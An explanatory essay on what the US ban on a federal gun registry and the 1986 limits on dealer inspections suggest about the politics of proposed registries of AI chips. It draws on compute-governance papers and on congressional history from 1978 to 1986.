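# What the US ban on a gun registry and limits on dealer inspections suggest for AI chip registries

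## What a registry of AI chips would do, and why gun law is compared with it

A registry of AI chips would be a central government record of who holds the specialised processors that train and run AI models, and where those processors are. Researchers have proposed such registries in some detail since 2023, mostly to help with enforcement. A government that banned some kinds of AI training would need a way to detect violations. It could list the chips in private hands and send inspectors to data centers, the large buildings that house most of these chips.

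The United States has long had a similar argument about guns. Federal law requires gun dealers to hold licences and keep sales records, but the Firearms Owners' Protection Act of 1986 (the 1986 Act) barred federal regulators from creating a registry of guns or gun owners and limited routine inspections of dealers to one in twelve months. This history is little help in judging whether a government could build and check a chip registry, but it may be more useful for anticipating the political resistance to one. The chip proposals discuss the politics much less than the engineering.

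### Why chips look easy to track

An AI chip is usually a GPU (a type of processor first designed to draw graphics) built for data centers rather than for games. In 2023 the most common ones, Nvidia's A100 and H100, cost between $10,000 and $40,000 each, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk that an employee of the AI company Anthropic wrote in a personal capacity. A training run, the computation that produces a model, uses hundreds or thousands of these chips together for weeks or months, according to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Ordinary computers are a poor substitute. The Asterisk essay estimated that training the language model GPT-3 on laptops would have required about 10,000 of them running for a month. The laptops would have cost $24 million, compared with perhaps $4 million to $12 million for the real training run, and the set-up would have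 been unworkable anyway.

The hardware matters to a regulator because little else about training is visible. Shavit points out that a run that produces a useful model and a run that produces a criminal tool need the same machines and differ at most in their code and data. Nobody can tell them apart from outside the building. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) gave four reasons for thinking that governments could regulate the machines. Big clusters of chips draw a lot of power and are hard to hide. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can withhold them, which is much harder to do with data or an algorithm. Computing power can be measured. Very few companies can make the chips.

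This argument depends mostly on how few companies are involved in making AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to fabricate these processors. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three manufacturers, while each controlled item in the nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 worldwide. AI chips also make up only roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, according to an earlier estimate by Belfield and co-authors.

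This argument is most convincing when chips leave the factory, before they spread out among buyers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how some customers buy directly from Nvidia, while others buy from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, or from small resellers around the world. Smugglers have exploited this. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 despite US export controls. A sceptic can take that figure as evidence that chips are hard to track, while an advocate can answer that they went missing because there was no register. Both seem partly right, since chips are easy to count as they leave a handful of factories but have so far been hard to track through three or four changes of hands.

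### What an entry would record

Each registry entry would record at least a chip's identifier, owner and location. Manufacturers already put unique numbers on AI chips, and the Asterisk essay calls these relatively hard to remove. Sastry and colleagues are less sure, and consider it an open question how to add a cheap identifier without harming the chip.

Shavit gives the fullest account of how chips would be registered. Monitors would count production at the fabrication plants, fewer than two dozen of which could make suitable chips in 2023. The plants send the silicon wafers to other firms, which cut them up and package the pieces. If anything went missing on the way, whoever held it last would be accountable for it. When a finished chip reached its final owner, the registrar would record its number under that owner's name, and would change the name if the chip were resold. Owners would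 also report damaged chips, and if one of them reported a large number lost or destroyed beyond recognition, investigators would check whether the report was false.

That last stage is an obvious place to cheat, because a chip recorded as out of use can keep working somewhere else. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is stricter here, counting a broken or surplus chip as a working one until officials have overseen its destruction and filed a certificate.

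A registry of AI chips is meant to stop companies from hiding chips from inspectors. Inspections would still be needed, because a list of owners doesn't show how the chips are used. In Shavit's scheme, inspectors examine a random sample of a company's chips for traces of forbidden training, and the result means something only if the sample is drawn from all the chips the company has. If a company owns 10,000 chips, declares 9,000 and trains a forbidden model on the other 1,000, inspectors could examine every declared chip and find nothing wrong.

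Existing US export records do not do the job of a chip registry. Avellar and Grunewald note that export licences and filings capture cumulative shipments rather than current stock, and that the general record-keeping rule for exporters does not cover inventory logs. Each resale, breakdown or theft widens the gap between the number of chips a customer has received and the number of working chips it still has.

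### The proposals from 2023 to 2026

The proposals differ mainly in who must report and how small an owner they cover. Shavit wanted an international consortium of governments to keep the directory, and would have exempted individual buyers if they held only a small fraction of the chips. Shavit wrote that policing people's personal computers would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

Sastry and colleagues sketched a ledger to which chip producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer, and which auditors could check for diversion. They offered it as an option rather than a recommendation, and the nineteen authors disagreed about which options were desirable. They said a government should first work out what privacy interests such tracking might infringe, how corrupt or oppressive officials might misuse the information, and how far the rules could exempt small consumers.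 But they also noted that governments already track many private transactions. American businesses, for example, must report cash payments above $10,000 to the tax authority.

Before the 2024 election, the research group Convergence Analysis proposed a purely American registry, run by the Commerce Department and starting with two or three vendors, since Nvidia and AMD then held over 95 percent of the market. The group expected little harm to innovation, because registration by itself restricts nothing. But it said a registry would make later restrictions more feasible, such as caps on how much computing power an organisation may hold, and it expected worries about government overreach. In the American gun debate, too, people who object to a registry are often objecting to what somebody could do with it later.

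Belfield's paper, dated September 2024 and published online in July 2025, proposes a registry that would start small and tighten in phases. In the first phase, the registry would track chips from fabrication to destruction using reports from as few as six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The second phase would add random physical audits and a chain of custody, which makes the latest holder responsible for a missing chip. In the third, manufacturers would build in features that confirm a chip's location or stop it working without renewed permission. Finally, the participating states would refuse advanced chips to countries outside the system. The order is politically shrewd because only six very large firms would have anything to report at first.

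The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would require far more. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every intellectual task. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP) in total, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspection.

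The chip limit follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at a realistic but optimistic pace would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore do a small training run, but a prohibited one would be very slow.

Each country would have 120 days to submit a register of its clusters, listing the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips, and would have to update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and prior approval. Scher and colleagues considered also registering loose chips outside the large clusters but decided against it, partly because they expect few such chips to remain unaccounted for.

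That restraint may not last. According to the same paper, better methods have been cutting the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year, so the size of cluster worth monitoring shrinks at the same rate. If the trend continued, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below a single H100 within three years to give the same assurance. Scher and colleagues want restrictions on AI research partly to prevent this. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try. A registry that begins with a few corporations could therefore come under pressure to cover small firms and then individuals, becoming more like a gun registry with each step.

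More recently, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rated a registry as achievable in the near term. *The Closing Window* (2026) urges governments to identify stockpiles of chips before they become too hard to find. It also advises, in effect, against letting chips become as widely owned as guns. It suggests limits on direct sales to small buyers, who would rent computing power over the internet instead, because chips scattered among many small owners would be much harder to collect later.

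### Why guns, and what gun law requires

People working on AI governance compared chips with guns early on. One of them asked on a public forum for historical models of a system in which regulators always know who holds which numbered chips, and suggested nuclear material, firearms, some financial instruments, cars and real estate. The poster wanted a physical, economically important object with both civilian and harmful uses, whose owners must register it and report transfers or face penalties, but acknowledged that many of the candidates lacked some of these traits. American guns are mostly unregistered, so they are a poor model for a chip registry, though a fairly useful warning. Sastry and colleagues make a narrower comparison between unregistered "ghost chips" and "ghost guns", which are privately made firearms without serial numbers. They argue that ghost chips are the smaller worry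 because nobody can build an advanced chip factory in secret.

The basic federal gun statute is the Gun Control Act of 1968. It requires a federal licence for anyone in the business of importing, manufacturing or dealing in firearms. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issues the licences and inspects the dealers.

Before a licensed dealer hands over a gun, the buyer fills in Form 4473. ATF's regulations require the buyer to give their name, address, date and place of birth, height, weight, race and citizenship, and to certify that the law does not prohibit them from having a gun. ATF's instructions tell the dealer to prepare the form "in original only at the licensed premises". Dealers keep their records at their place of business and need not send them to the government unless the statute expressly says so (OMB.report, *18 USC 923 Licensing*). There is no federal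 central database of dealers' sales, and private sellers need not keep records at all, as the gun-control group Giffords complains.

### Four arrangements that people confuse

A central registry, sellers' records, business licensing, and inspection give a government quite different powers, and it can have any of them without the others. Discussions of "tracking" guns or chips tend to conflate them.

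With a central registry, officials can start from a person or a place and look up what is there. With only sellers' records, they have to start from a particular item. If police find a gun at a crime scene, ATF can trace its serial number from the maker to the dealer and ask who bought it, but it cannot search all dealers' records at once to find out who owns guns in a particular town. This limit is serious for chips because a regulator looking for prohibited training would rarely have a suspicious chip in hand. It would want to know where large numbers of chips had collected, which is hard to learn from sellers' records once resales begin.

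Something like sellers' records for chips already exists privately. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that Nvidia now requires specialised cloud companies outside the United States, as a condition of doing business, to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their GPUs are. This could give a government much of what a registry would, but only if the government could get the data from Nvidia.

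Licensing controls who may do something, and it need not produce a list of objects. Gun dealers need a federal licence, but their ordinary customers do not. Some chip proposals would put the burden on the customer instead. Belfield suggests that only developers who submit to oversight should be allowed to gather the huge concentrations of chips needed for the largest training runs.

An inspection is a visit to check records against what is on site. ATF officers can check a dealer's books and stock without a warrant or any suspicion of an offence, but ATF's inspection rule allows these record-keeping checks only once in twelve months, with exceptions for traced guns and criminal investigations. Inspectors in a data center would compare the serial numbers on a sample of machines with a list. Avellar and Grunewald stress that inspectors can confirm the right chips are present only if they have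 a record of which chips should be there. That record need not be central, because the company can supply its own inventory before the visit.

A registry combined with inspections can still fail to detect smuggling. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle servers to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the scheme involved showing inspectors dummy machines, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of the missing servers. Inspectors who only read the stickers would not have noticed that the servers were gone.

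The 1986 Act banned a central gun registry and limited inspections of dealers, but it largely kept dealer licensing and dealers' own records in place.

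## How Congress came to ban a federal gun registry, 1978 to 1986

The federal ban on a gun registry began as a reaction to a 1978 Carter administration proposal to collect reports of gun sales without the buyers' names. Congress blocked the plan within months by refusing to fund it, and in 1986 wrote a wider ban into permanent law. For people who want a chip registry, it matters whether such a modest rule could provoke that reaction on its own, or whether gun owners were mostly angry with ATF about other things.

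### A reporting rule without names

Gun owners already had some reason to expect attempts at registration. According to *Gun Control*, a briefing written for Congress (Hogan 1982), a presidential commission recommended in 1967 that every state register all handguns, rifles and shotguns, and that Congress step in for any state that had not done so within five years. In the summer of 1968, after the murders of Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy, members of Congress introduced four major registration or licensing bills, but none came close to passing (Vizzard 1999, *The Gun Control Act of 1968*). Senator Joseph Tydings, the most visible sponsor, lost his seat in 1970, and for the next twenty years his defeat symbolized the risk of supporting gun control. By the mid-1970s President Gerald Ford, a Republican, had told Congress that he was "unalterably opposed to Federal registration of guns",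 according to papers in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library.

The Gun Control Act of 1968 gave the Treasury Department, which then housed ATF, a general power to require reports from dealers. Treasury's first regulations under the act did not require dealers to report their sales, but ATF tried to add that requirement in 1978.

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms' *Firearms Regulations* (1978), a proposal published on 21 March 1978, would have required every licensed manufacturer, importer and dealer to send ATF a quarterly report of the guns it had sold or otherwise disposed of, within 30 days of the quarter's end. If a gun went to another licensed business, the report would have covered how it travelled and which carrier took it. If it went to a private buyer, the report would have given the date and a description of the gun, but "shall not contain the name and address" of the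 buyer.

The same notice contained three less controversial proposals. Dealers would have had to telephone ATF within 24 hours of discovering a theft or loss. Manufacturers would have had to report their production each quarter. Every new gun would have carried a standardized 14-character serial number showing its maker, year and model, so that investigators would stop confusing one gun with another.

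ATF said the sales reports would help it trace guns used in crimes, notice unusual flows of guns, and identify dealers selling illegally. It gave no cost estimate and asked the firearms industry to comment on the cost.

According to Hogan, the National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest gun owners' group, said the plan amounted to national registration by the "backdoor". Treasury answered that it wanted the information only to speed up tracing and follow the flow of the gun trade. Hogan confirms that the reports would have included each gun's serial number but not the buyer's name.

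These reports would not have been a registry under the definition used earlier for chips, because no entry would have identified the final owner. But the NRA's charge had some basis. ATF would have had a central file showing which dealer had sold which gun, and that dealer would have had the buyer's name on a form in the shop. ATF could then have found the owner with one more inquiry, and a later rule could have added the name to the reports. The ledger of chip transfers that Sastry and colleagues sketched has much the same structure.

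### How Congress stopped it with a spending law

The House Judiciary Committee's crime subcommittee held hearings on 4 and 18 May, published as *Treasury's proposed gun regulations* (1978). Congress could block the regulations without settling their merits by using an appropriations rider, a clause in a spending law that forbids an agency to use money for a stated purpose. A rider leaves the agency's legal powers unchanged, but its staff can't be paid to do the forbidden work.

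By late June the Senate's version of the Treasury spending bill contained such a clause. In the 27 June debate, printed in the Congressional Record (1978), Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine supported the rider and said the proposed rule had caused "considerable controversy" among citizens worried about their right to own guns. The House had gone further and cut $4.2 million from ATF's budget. Treasury Secretary Michael Blumenthal wrote to Muskie that the cut made no sense as a way of stopping the rule, since the 1979 budget held no money for it. The cut would instead eliminate more than 200 permanent positions at ATF and almost two-thirds of its technical training, some of which went to local police. Muskie agreed that the cut could be "damagingly punitive" and opposed it.

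Both chambers passed the ban on spending, and Treasury withdrew the proposal on 27 February 1979. Spending laws normally last a year, but Congress kept the ban after the withdrawal by renewing it 34 years in a row, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Federal Gun Registry Prohibitions and ATF Record Retention Requirements* (2024). In the law for fiscal year 2012, enacted in November 2011, Congress added the word "hereafter", which made the ban permanent unless a later Congress repeals it.

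The 2012 wording covers much more than quarterly reports. It forbids spending on "consolidating or centralizing" dealers' records of the guns they acquire and sell, "or any portion thereof", within the Department of Justice, which now includes ATF. The ban would therefore apply even if ATF copied only serial numbers and dates, without names, into a central file.

Opponents of later reporting rules have also tried to block them through spending bills, with less success. In February 2011 the House voted 277 to 149 to deny money for a new ATF rule on reporting multiple sales, according to *U.S. House Votes to Block Unauthorized Record Keeping on Gun Owners* (2011), a notice from NRA-ILA, the NRA's lobbying arm. In 2026 dealers still had to report multiple sales of rifles. Republicans tried to end that requirement through the 2026 spending package, but the final version left the change out, according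 to the Office of Rep. Bobby Scott, a Democrat. In April 2026 the group Gun Owners of America praised a House spending bill for 2027 that it said would delete ATF's "illegal gun registry", as quoted in Bearing Arms' *New Funding Bill for DOJ Includes Big Cut to ATF Budget* (2026).

### The complaints about ATF's prosecutions

The best-known history of the 1986 Act is *The Firearms Owners' Protection Act* by the lawyer David Hardy (1986). Hardy calls the fight over reporting the "opening skirmish" and dates the serious conflict to Senate hearings that began in 1979. He was not neutral, since he had directed a study of ATF for a gun-rights foundation, but his account is detailed. It focuses mostly on how ATF treated collectors and small dealers.

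ATF grew out of a tax unit that pursued makers of illegal liquor, and that work was disappearing as the price of sugar rose. Its agents raided nearly 3,000 illegal stills in 1972 and 381 in 1978, according to an article by Hardy that a senator had reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Senate Floor Debates* (1985). Almost 40 percent of the agency's manpower had been working on illegal liquor. Managers wanted gun cases instead, and collectors were easier and safer targets than armed criminals.

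The 1968 law made such cases easy to bring. Congress had not defined when a seller was "engaged in the business" and so needed a licence, and courts upheld convictions for as few as four to six sales a year. An undercover agent could buy a gun or two from a collector at one show and a few more at the next, until there were enough sales for a felony charge. Agents could then seize the whole collection on the theory that its owner intended to use it in the offence. An honest mistake was no defence, and the government could try to keep the guns even after an acquittal.

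Senator James McClure of Idaho opened the Senate debate in 1985 with examples of how ATF had treated individuals. One was Richard Boulin, a dealer and former policeman convicted of selling guns from a private collection without entering them in the business records. ATF agents had told Boulin that no entry was necessary, and the head of ATF wrote the same thing to a senator while Boulin was awaiting trial. Another was Bob Wampler, a Virginia executive who waited nearly three years for ATF to return 70 guns, although prosecutors never brought charges. *No Surrender* (Hardy, 2011), an account written for the NRA, quotes Senator Dennis DeConcini, an Arizona Democrat who chaired the first hearing, as saying the testimony described conduct that "borders on the criminal".

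Vizzard, a former ATF agent, puts more of the blame on the statute. It required ATF to give a ten-dollar licence to almost anyone who applied, including many people who only wanted to buy guns at wholesale prices. ATF then refused to renew licences for people who were not really in business, while prosecuting others who sold guns without a licence. Vizzard thinks these policies contradicted each other less than they seemed to, but says the results "proved disastrous for ATF". The two accounts are fairly consistent. A vague law gave agents too much discretion, and some of them used it badly. It is hard to say how common the worst cases were, because most descriptions come from defendants and their allies.

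Congress was ready to believe them anyway. In July 1981 the House voted 279 to 141 to take $5 million from ATF's salaries and expenses, according to Voteview's *97th Congress > House > Vote 160* (1981). In 1982 a Senate subcommittee on the Constitution published a report that summarized the abuses described in the hearings and explained how a reform bill would address them. Hardy, on his website Arms and the Law, treats it as the best short guide to the complaints. The full Senate Judiciary Committee adopted the same view that June. Its majority wrote in *Federal Firearms Owners Protection Act* (1982) of enforcement "aimed at harassing, burdening, and harming" law-abiding gun owners. Senator Edward Kennedy dissented.

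### From the first bill to the 1986 Act

According to Vizzard, a libertarian faction ousted the NRA's more moderate leaders in 1977. Two years later, the NRA's lobbying arm drafted a bill to rewrite the 1968 law. McClure, a Republican, introduced it in the Senate, and Harold Volkmer, a Missouri Democrat, introduced it in the House. Most of the bill dealt with prosecutions, seizures and licences, but even the first version barred any rule that would require dealers to transfer records to a government facility or establish a system of registration.

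The bill made no progress until the 1980 election gave Republicans the White House and the Senate. Treasury officials and the NRA then spent much of the next three years negotiating its text. According to Hardy, the NRA wanted a secure bar against anything resembling the 1978 proposal, and Treasury had no objection so long as it could keep three existing rules. These required dealers to hand over their records if they closed down, to report sales when Treasury asked, and to report anyone who bought two or more handguns within a short period.

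This was hard to draft. The bill would have repealed the general reporting power on which the three rules rested, so the rules needed another legal basis. But the NRA had always argued that the old law never authorised them, and it did not want to agree to a text implying otherwise. After trying several wordings, the drafters copied the substance of the rules into the bill, so that Congress itself imposed the duties.

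Some gun-rights activists saw this as surrender. Neal Knox, a former NRA official pushed out by its new leadership, argued that the compromise would "cancel" the ban on gathering registration information. Treasury replied that without the compromise, the government could not keep closed dealers' records and would have more trouble tracing guns. Mann (1984), in a set of White House memos titled *Latest News from the Gun Front*, complained that even the smallest change could seem evil to people who made a living "playing Paul Revere to the gunowners". The NRA's chief lobbyist, Warren Cassidy, preferred to take the deal, telling a senator that a partial gain was better than holding out for more.

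Senate leaders would not schedule a vote on the bill in 1984, so its sponsors attached it to an urgent spending measure and withdrew it only when the leaders promised to give it priority in the next Congress. The Senate passed it on 9 July 1985 by 79 votes to 15.

In the House, the bill went to the Judiciary Committee, whose chairman, Peter Rodino of New Jersey, pronounced it "dead on arrival". Volkmer tried to get around Rodino with a discharge petition, which takes a bill away from a committee if a majority of the House, 218 members, sign it. Only seven such petitions had succeeded in the previous 25 years. Members often refuse to sign on the grounds that the committee should have a chance to do its work, but Volkmer could reply that Rodino had already announced the outcome. After four months, 203 members had signed and another ten had promised to, according to Hardy's account for the NRA.

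Rodino saw that the petition would succeed and sent a weaker rival bill to the floor. On 10 April 1986, after two days of debate, the House replaced that bill's text with Volkmer's and passed the amended bill by 292 votes to 130. The Los Angeles Times' *The House* called the vote a victory for the NRA and a defeat for police groups such as the International Association of Chiefs of Police. Opponents won a ban on new machine guns for civilians, which a later section covers. The Senate accepted the House version on 6 May, and President Reagan signed it on 19 May.

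### What section 926(a) forbids

The registry ban is part of section 926(a) of title 18 of the US Code, which lets the government make rules to carry out the federal gun law. The ban is two sentences long, and several of its limits depend on small words.

The ban begins "No such rule or regulation", meaning rules made under that section. It therefore binds the Attorney General, who now has the rule-making power, and ATF, which exercises it. Congress could still create a registry by passing a law. The ban covers only rules issued after the Act became law in May 1986, so it does not cancel earlier ones.

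No new rule may require that dealers' records, or "any portion of the contents" of those records, be "recorded at or transferred to" a facility that the federal government, a state or a local authority owns, manages or controls. This stops ATF from collecting the records itself or having a state police force collect them on its behalf. It also rules out the approach the Carter administration had tried, because a quarterly report of serial numbers and dates is a portion of a dealer's records even if it leaves out every name.

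The same sentence forbids any rule that would establish "any system of registration of firearms, firearms owners, or firearms transactions or dispositions". A list of guns alone or owners alone would break this part of the ban. A rule ordering manufacturers to run a shared private database probably would too, even though no government facility would hold the data. Congress did not define "system of registration", and people have argued ever since about what counts. NRA-ILA (2004), for instance, maintained that ATF broke the law by computerising the records of dealers who had closed.

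The second sentence preserves the government's existing authority to ask, during a criminal investigation, what happened to a particular gun. The tracing system, described below, is based on that authority.

The 1986 Act also contains its own exceptions. Its full text, in the Congressional Record's *Senate Consideration of the House Bill & Passage of S.2414* (1986), says that dealers need not submit reports from their records except where the statute expressly requires it, which it does in several cases. A dealer that closes without a successor must deliver its records within 30 days. A dealer must report when one buyer acquires two or more handguns within five business days. A dealer who receives a letter demanding information must supply whatever the letter specifies, which can include everything the law requires the dealer to record. This power to demand information looks very broad on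 paper, and it arguably falls outside the ban, which mentions only rules.

Section 926(a) bars federal rules that would transfer dealers' records to a state, but a state can still pass a law creating a registry for its own residents. The Congressional Research Service notes that several states have licence or permit systems that form the basis for gun registries.

### The bans on keeping background checks

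The Brady Act of 1993 required dealers to run a background check before selling to an unlicensed customer, and the FBI built a national system to answer their inquiries. Each inquiry names a person who is trying to get a gun. If the FBI kept every inquiry, it would have a fairly good list of people who had bought guns from dealers since the system started, although it would miss private sales.

Section 103(i) of the same law bars federal agencies and employees from requiring that records generated by the background-check system go to a government facility, and from using the system to register guns, owners or sales. The only exception is for people whom the law bars from having guns. Section 103(i) is stricter than section 926(a) in one respect, since it applies to anything officials do and not only to the rules they write, but it covers only the background-check system.

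The spending law for 2004 also required the FBI to destroy identifying information about an approved buyer within 24 hours of telling the dealer that the sale may go ahead. Congress repeated this requirement every year and made it permanent in the same 2012 law that made the ATF rider permanent, again by adding "hereafter". Congress required officials to delete the data rather than trust a ban on misusing it. Anyone designing a check on chip buyers could copy this requirement quite directly, though deletion would defeat the purpose if the regulator later needed to know where the chips were.

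### Whether the 1978 proposal caused the ban

It is tempting to tell this as a story in which a small reporting rule provoked a permanent ban. That is about half right.

ATF's proposed reporting rule was clearly enough to set off a reaction in Congress. ATF published the proposal in March 1978, and by the end of June the Senate had a rider to block it. The Senate hearings on ATF's prosecutions did not begin until the following year, so the Senate moved against the rule before it had heard most of the complaints about abusive enforcement. Democrats controlled both chambers and the White House, so this was not one party obstructing the other. Members of Congress apparently disliked the idea of central sales records enough to stop it even though the records would not have included buyers' names. The rule may not have been the only cause, since many of the disputed prosecutions were already under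 way and the new NRA leadership was looking for fights.

It works less well for the 1986 Act. McClure's opening speech in 1985 listed about a dozen things the bill would do, and a ban on registration was not among them. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *S.914 Report* on the 1984 version, witnesses particularly urged reforms on the definition of a dealer, private collections, inspections, forfeiture and criminal intent. The amendments that Rodino's side lost on the House floor were about intent and dealer licensing. When Hardy listed the gains for NRA members 25 years later, the ban on "certain gun databases" came last.

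Anger about prosecutions led Congress to pass the Act, which included a clause banning a registry because of the 1978 proposal. That clause was one of the politically easier parts of the bill because Treasury had already agreed to it in principle.

I would not conclude from this that a registry ban needed a scandal.

Congress renewed the rider for 34 years under presidents and majorities of both parties, and it would have blocked a central file of dealers' records even if the 1986 Act had failed. An agency in charge of AI chips would start without ATF's record of seized collections and ruined dealers, so it would face one less source of anger. The rider suggests that this might not protect the agency if an organised group saw its first reporting rule as a step towards something worse.

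### The argument that registration leads to confiscation

Gun owners feared that a registry would lead to confiscation. They argued that a registry does no harm at first, but gives the government a record of who has which guns and where. If a later Congress banned some of those guns, officials could use the list to find them. Without a list, they would have to rely on owners to come forward.

Fears of a gun ban had some basis. Hogan lists a 1981 House bill that would have prohibited private possession of handguns except by authorised pistol clubs, and names national handgun registration among other ideas being discussed. Such bills had little chance of passing, as Congress had accepted only minor changes to the 1968 law. But many opponents of gun control valued guns partly as a defence against a tyrannical government, and on that view a list of gun owners would be most dangerous if such a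 government came to power, even if that looks unlikely today.

ATF's conduct made the fear of confiscation more concrete. Collectors who had heard about Wampler's 70 guns knew that federal agents had taken lawful property and kept it for years. Supporters of the 1986 Act also appealed to privacy, which appears in the bill's formal title. A person could object to a government list of gun owners on privacy grounds without expecting confiscation.

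Opponents of the ban replied that registration takes nobody's gun away, and that confiscation would need a separate law, which Congress could debate when somebody proposed it. Civilians can still own and transfer machine guns that were lawfully registered before the 1986 cutoff, so federal registration has not always ended in seizure. ATF also seized guns from collectors without any general registry, which suggests that limiting forfeiture was a more direct remedy than banning a registry. Supporters of gun control thought federal rules were necessary because guns from states with weak laws supplied black markets in states with strict ones.

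The confiscation argument also has a weakness as a defence of section 926(a), because a Congress willing to ban and collect guns would presumably be willing to repeal the registry ban too. The ban can still prevent an administration from building the list by itself, and force a future Congress to start from nothing. Compiling a list of existing guns would take years and many owners would refuse to cooperate, so that delay matters a good deal to people who fear confiscation.

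The link between registering and collecting is less speculative for chips than for guns. A chip owner who feared that registration would lead to confiscation could quote *The Closing Window*, which warns that chips could become too scattered to collect.

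## Limiting gun-dealer inspections to one in twelve months

The 1986 Act limits ATF to one routine inspection of each dealer in twelve months, but in recent years ATF has inspected only about one dealer in nine annually. A shortage of inspectors has held down the number of inspections far more than the law has. The Act may have weakened enforcement more by making it harder to punish the violations inspectors found than by limiting inspections.

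### Inspections before 1986

Under the 1968 law, dealers had to make their records available "at all reasonable times", and federal officials could enter during business hours to examine records, guns and ammunition. The law set no limit on the number of visits, and officials did not need to suspect a violation. The old wording appears in the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Licensing* section.

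The Supreme Court upheld these inspections in United States v. Biswell (1972), although the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and officials normally need a warrant to search private premises. *Compliance Inspections Under the Gun Control Act*, by Ficaretta and Reeves, explains why the Court made an exception. The Court compared a dealer who lets an inspector in to a householder who lets in officers with a search warrant. Both are submitting to lawful authority, so it does not matter whether they truly consented. The inspector's authority came from a statute that carefully limited the time, place and scope of the search. Dealers also chose to take out a licence knowing about the inspections.

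In Biswell, the Supreme Court left it to Congress to decide how many visits were too many. Dealers and their allies said ATF was abusing its freedom to inspect. According to Ficaretta (an ATF lawyer for 26 years) and Reeves, the legislative history of the 1986 Act shows concern that officers harassed dealers by spending hours or days in their records without reason to expect violations. This was partly a complaint about the law itself, since the 1968 Act did not require officers to have such a reason.

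### What the law allows now

Congress rewrote section 923(g) of title 18 in the 1986 Act, and the new inspection rules took effect that November. An officer can ask a federal magistrate for a warrant if the officer has reasonable cause to believe that a dealer has broken the gun law and that the premises hold evidence of it. Reasonable cause is easier to show than the "probable cause" needed for an ordinary criminal search. According to Ficaretta and Reeves, ATF rarely applies for these warrants and relies on routine visits or ordinary search warrants instead.

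The 1986 text allowed an inspection without a warrant in three situations:

- during a criminal investigation of somebody other than the dealer;
- to find out what happened to particular guns in a criminal investigation;
- to check that the dealer was keeping proper records, but "not more than once during any twelve-month period".

Congress loosened the inspection limit on 13 September 1994. When ATF traces a gun to a dealer in a criminal investigation, it can now check at any time whether the dealer kept proper records for that gun. The 1986 law already let officers find out who had bought such a gun. The amendment does not allow an extra routine inspection of the dealer's other records. The 1994 law also required dealers to report thefts and losses within 48 hours of discovering them, much as ATF had proposed in 1978.

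One inspection can last several days. After telling the dealer that it has finished, ATF generally has to wait twelve months before another routine visit, although Ficaretta and Reeves knew of no official guidance on how to count that period. Inspectors may examine the stock and the records that gun law requires, but not general business papers such as invoices. The limit does not apply to records kept under the older National Firearms Act, which covers machine guns and some other weapons, so ATF can inspect those records as often as it likes.

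Ficaretta and Reeves wrote in 2015 that ATF usually telephoned dealers to make an appointment. But ATF's *Firearms Compliance Inspections*, a guide last updated in April 2025, says dealers will generally get no notice. Inspectors count every gun in the shop and compare the count with the dealer's records of guns acquired and sold. They also read the forms buyers filled in. A dealer who refuses to let them in risks losing the licence.

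The physical count during an inspection matters because a permanent clause in the 2013 spending law forbids ATF to issue or carry out any rule that would make dealers take an inventory. If inspectors do not visit a shop for ten years, federal rules do not require anyone to check during that time whether the guns listed in its books are still there. The dealer must report a missing gun, but only after noticing that it is gone.

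### Weaker penalties

The 1986 Act also made it harder to revoke a dealer's licence after an inspection. Previously, the government could revoke a licence for violating any provision of the gun law. Congress inserted the word "willfully", so that an innocent mistake would no longer be enough. It also barred ATF from revoking a licence over conduct for which a court had acquitted the dealer, and let dealers who challenged a revocation in court present new evidence.

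Congress did not define "willfully". ATF's *Defining “Willfully” for Firearms Violations* (2026), a proposed rule discussed below, reviews how the courts have read it. At least nine federal appeals courts have held that ATF can revoke a licence if the dealer knew of a legal duty and either purposely disregarded it or was "plainly indifferent" to it. This standard is less demanding than the criminal one, which requires the dealer to know that the conduct was unlawful.

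Inspections help ATF prove that a dealer knew the rules. Investigators go through the rules with dealers during licensing inspections, and ATF has later argued that this put the dealers on notice. If a dealer repeats the same mistakes, ATF can more easily argue that they were wilful, so a revocation often takes at least two visits. The twelve-month limit can delay the second visit, though ATF has usually taken much longer than that to return.

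The 1986 Act also reduced the penalty for falsifying records. The 1968 law allowed up to five years in prison for any violation. The 1986 Act set a maximum of one year for licensed dealers who knowingly made false entries in their required records, which made the offence a misdemeanour. Prosecutors have less reason to spend time on a misdemeanour, yet a dealer who sells guns to traffickers may well need to falsify records to hide the sales.

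### How often ATF inspects dealers

ATF's stated goal is to inspect every dealer once every three years. In 2023 it inspected about 9,050, or 11 percent, according to the gun-control group Everytown. If ATF chose 11 percent of dealers at random each year, about 70 percent (0.89³) would go three years without an inspection, and about 31 percent (0.89¹⁰) would go ten.

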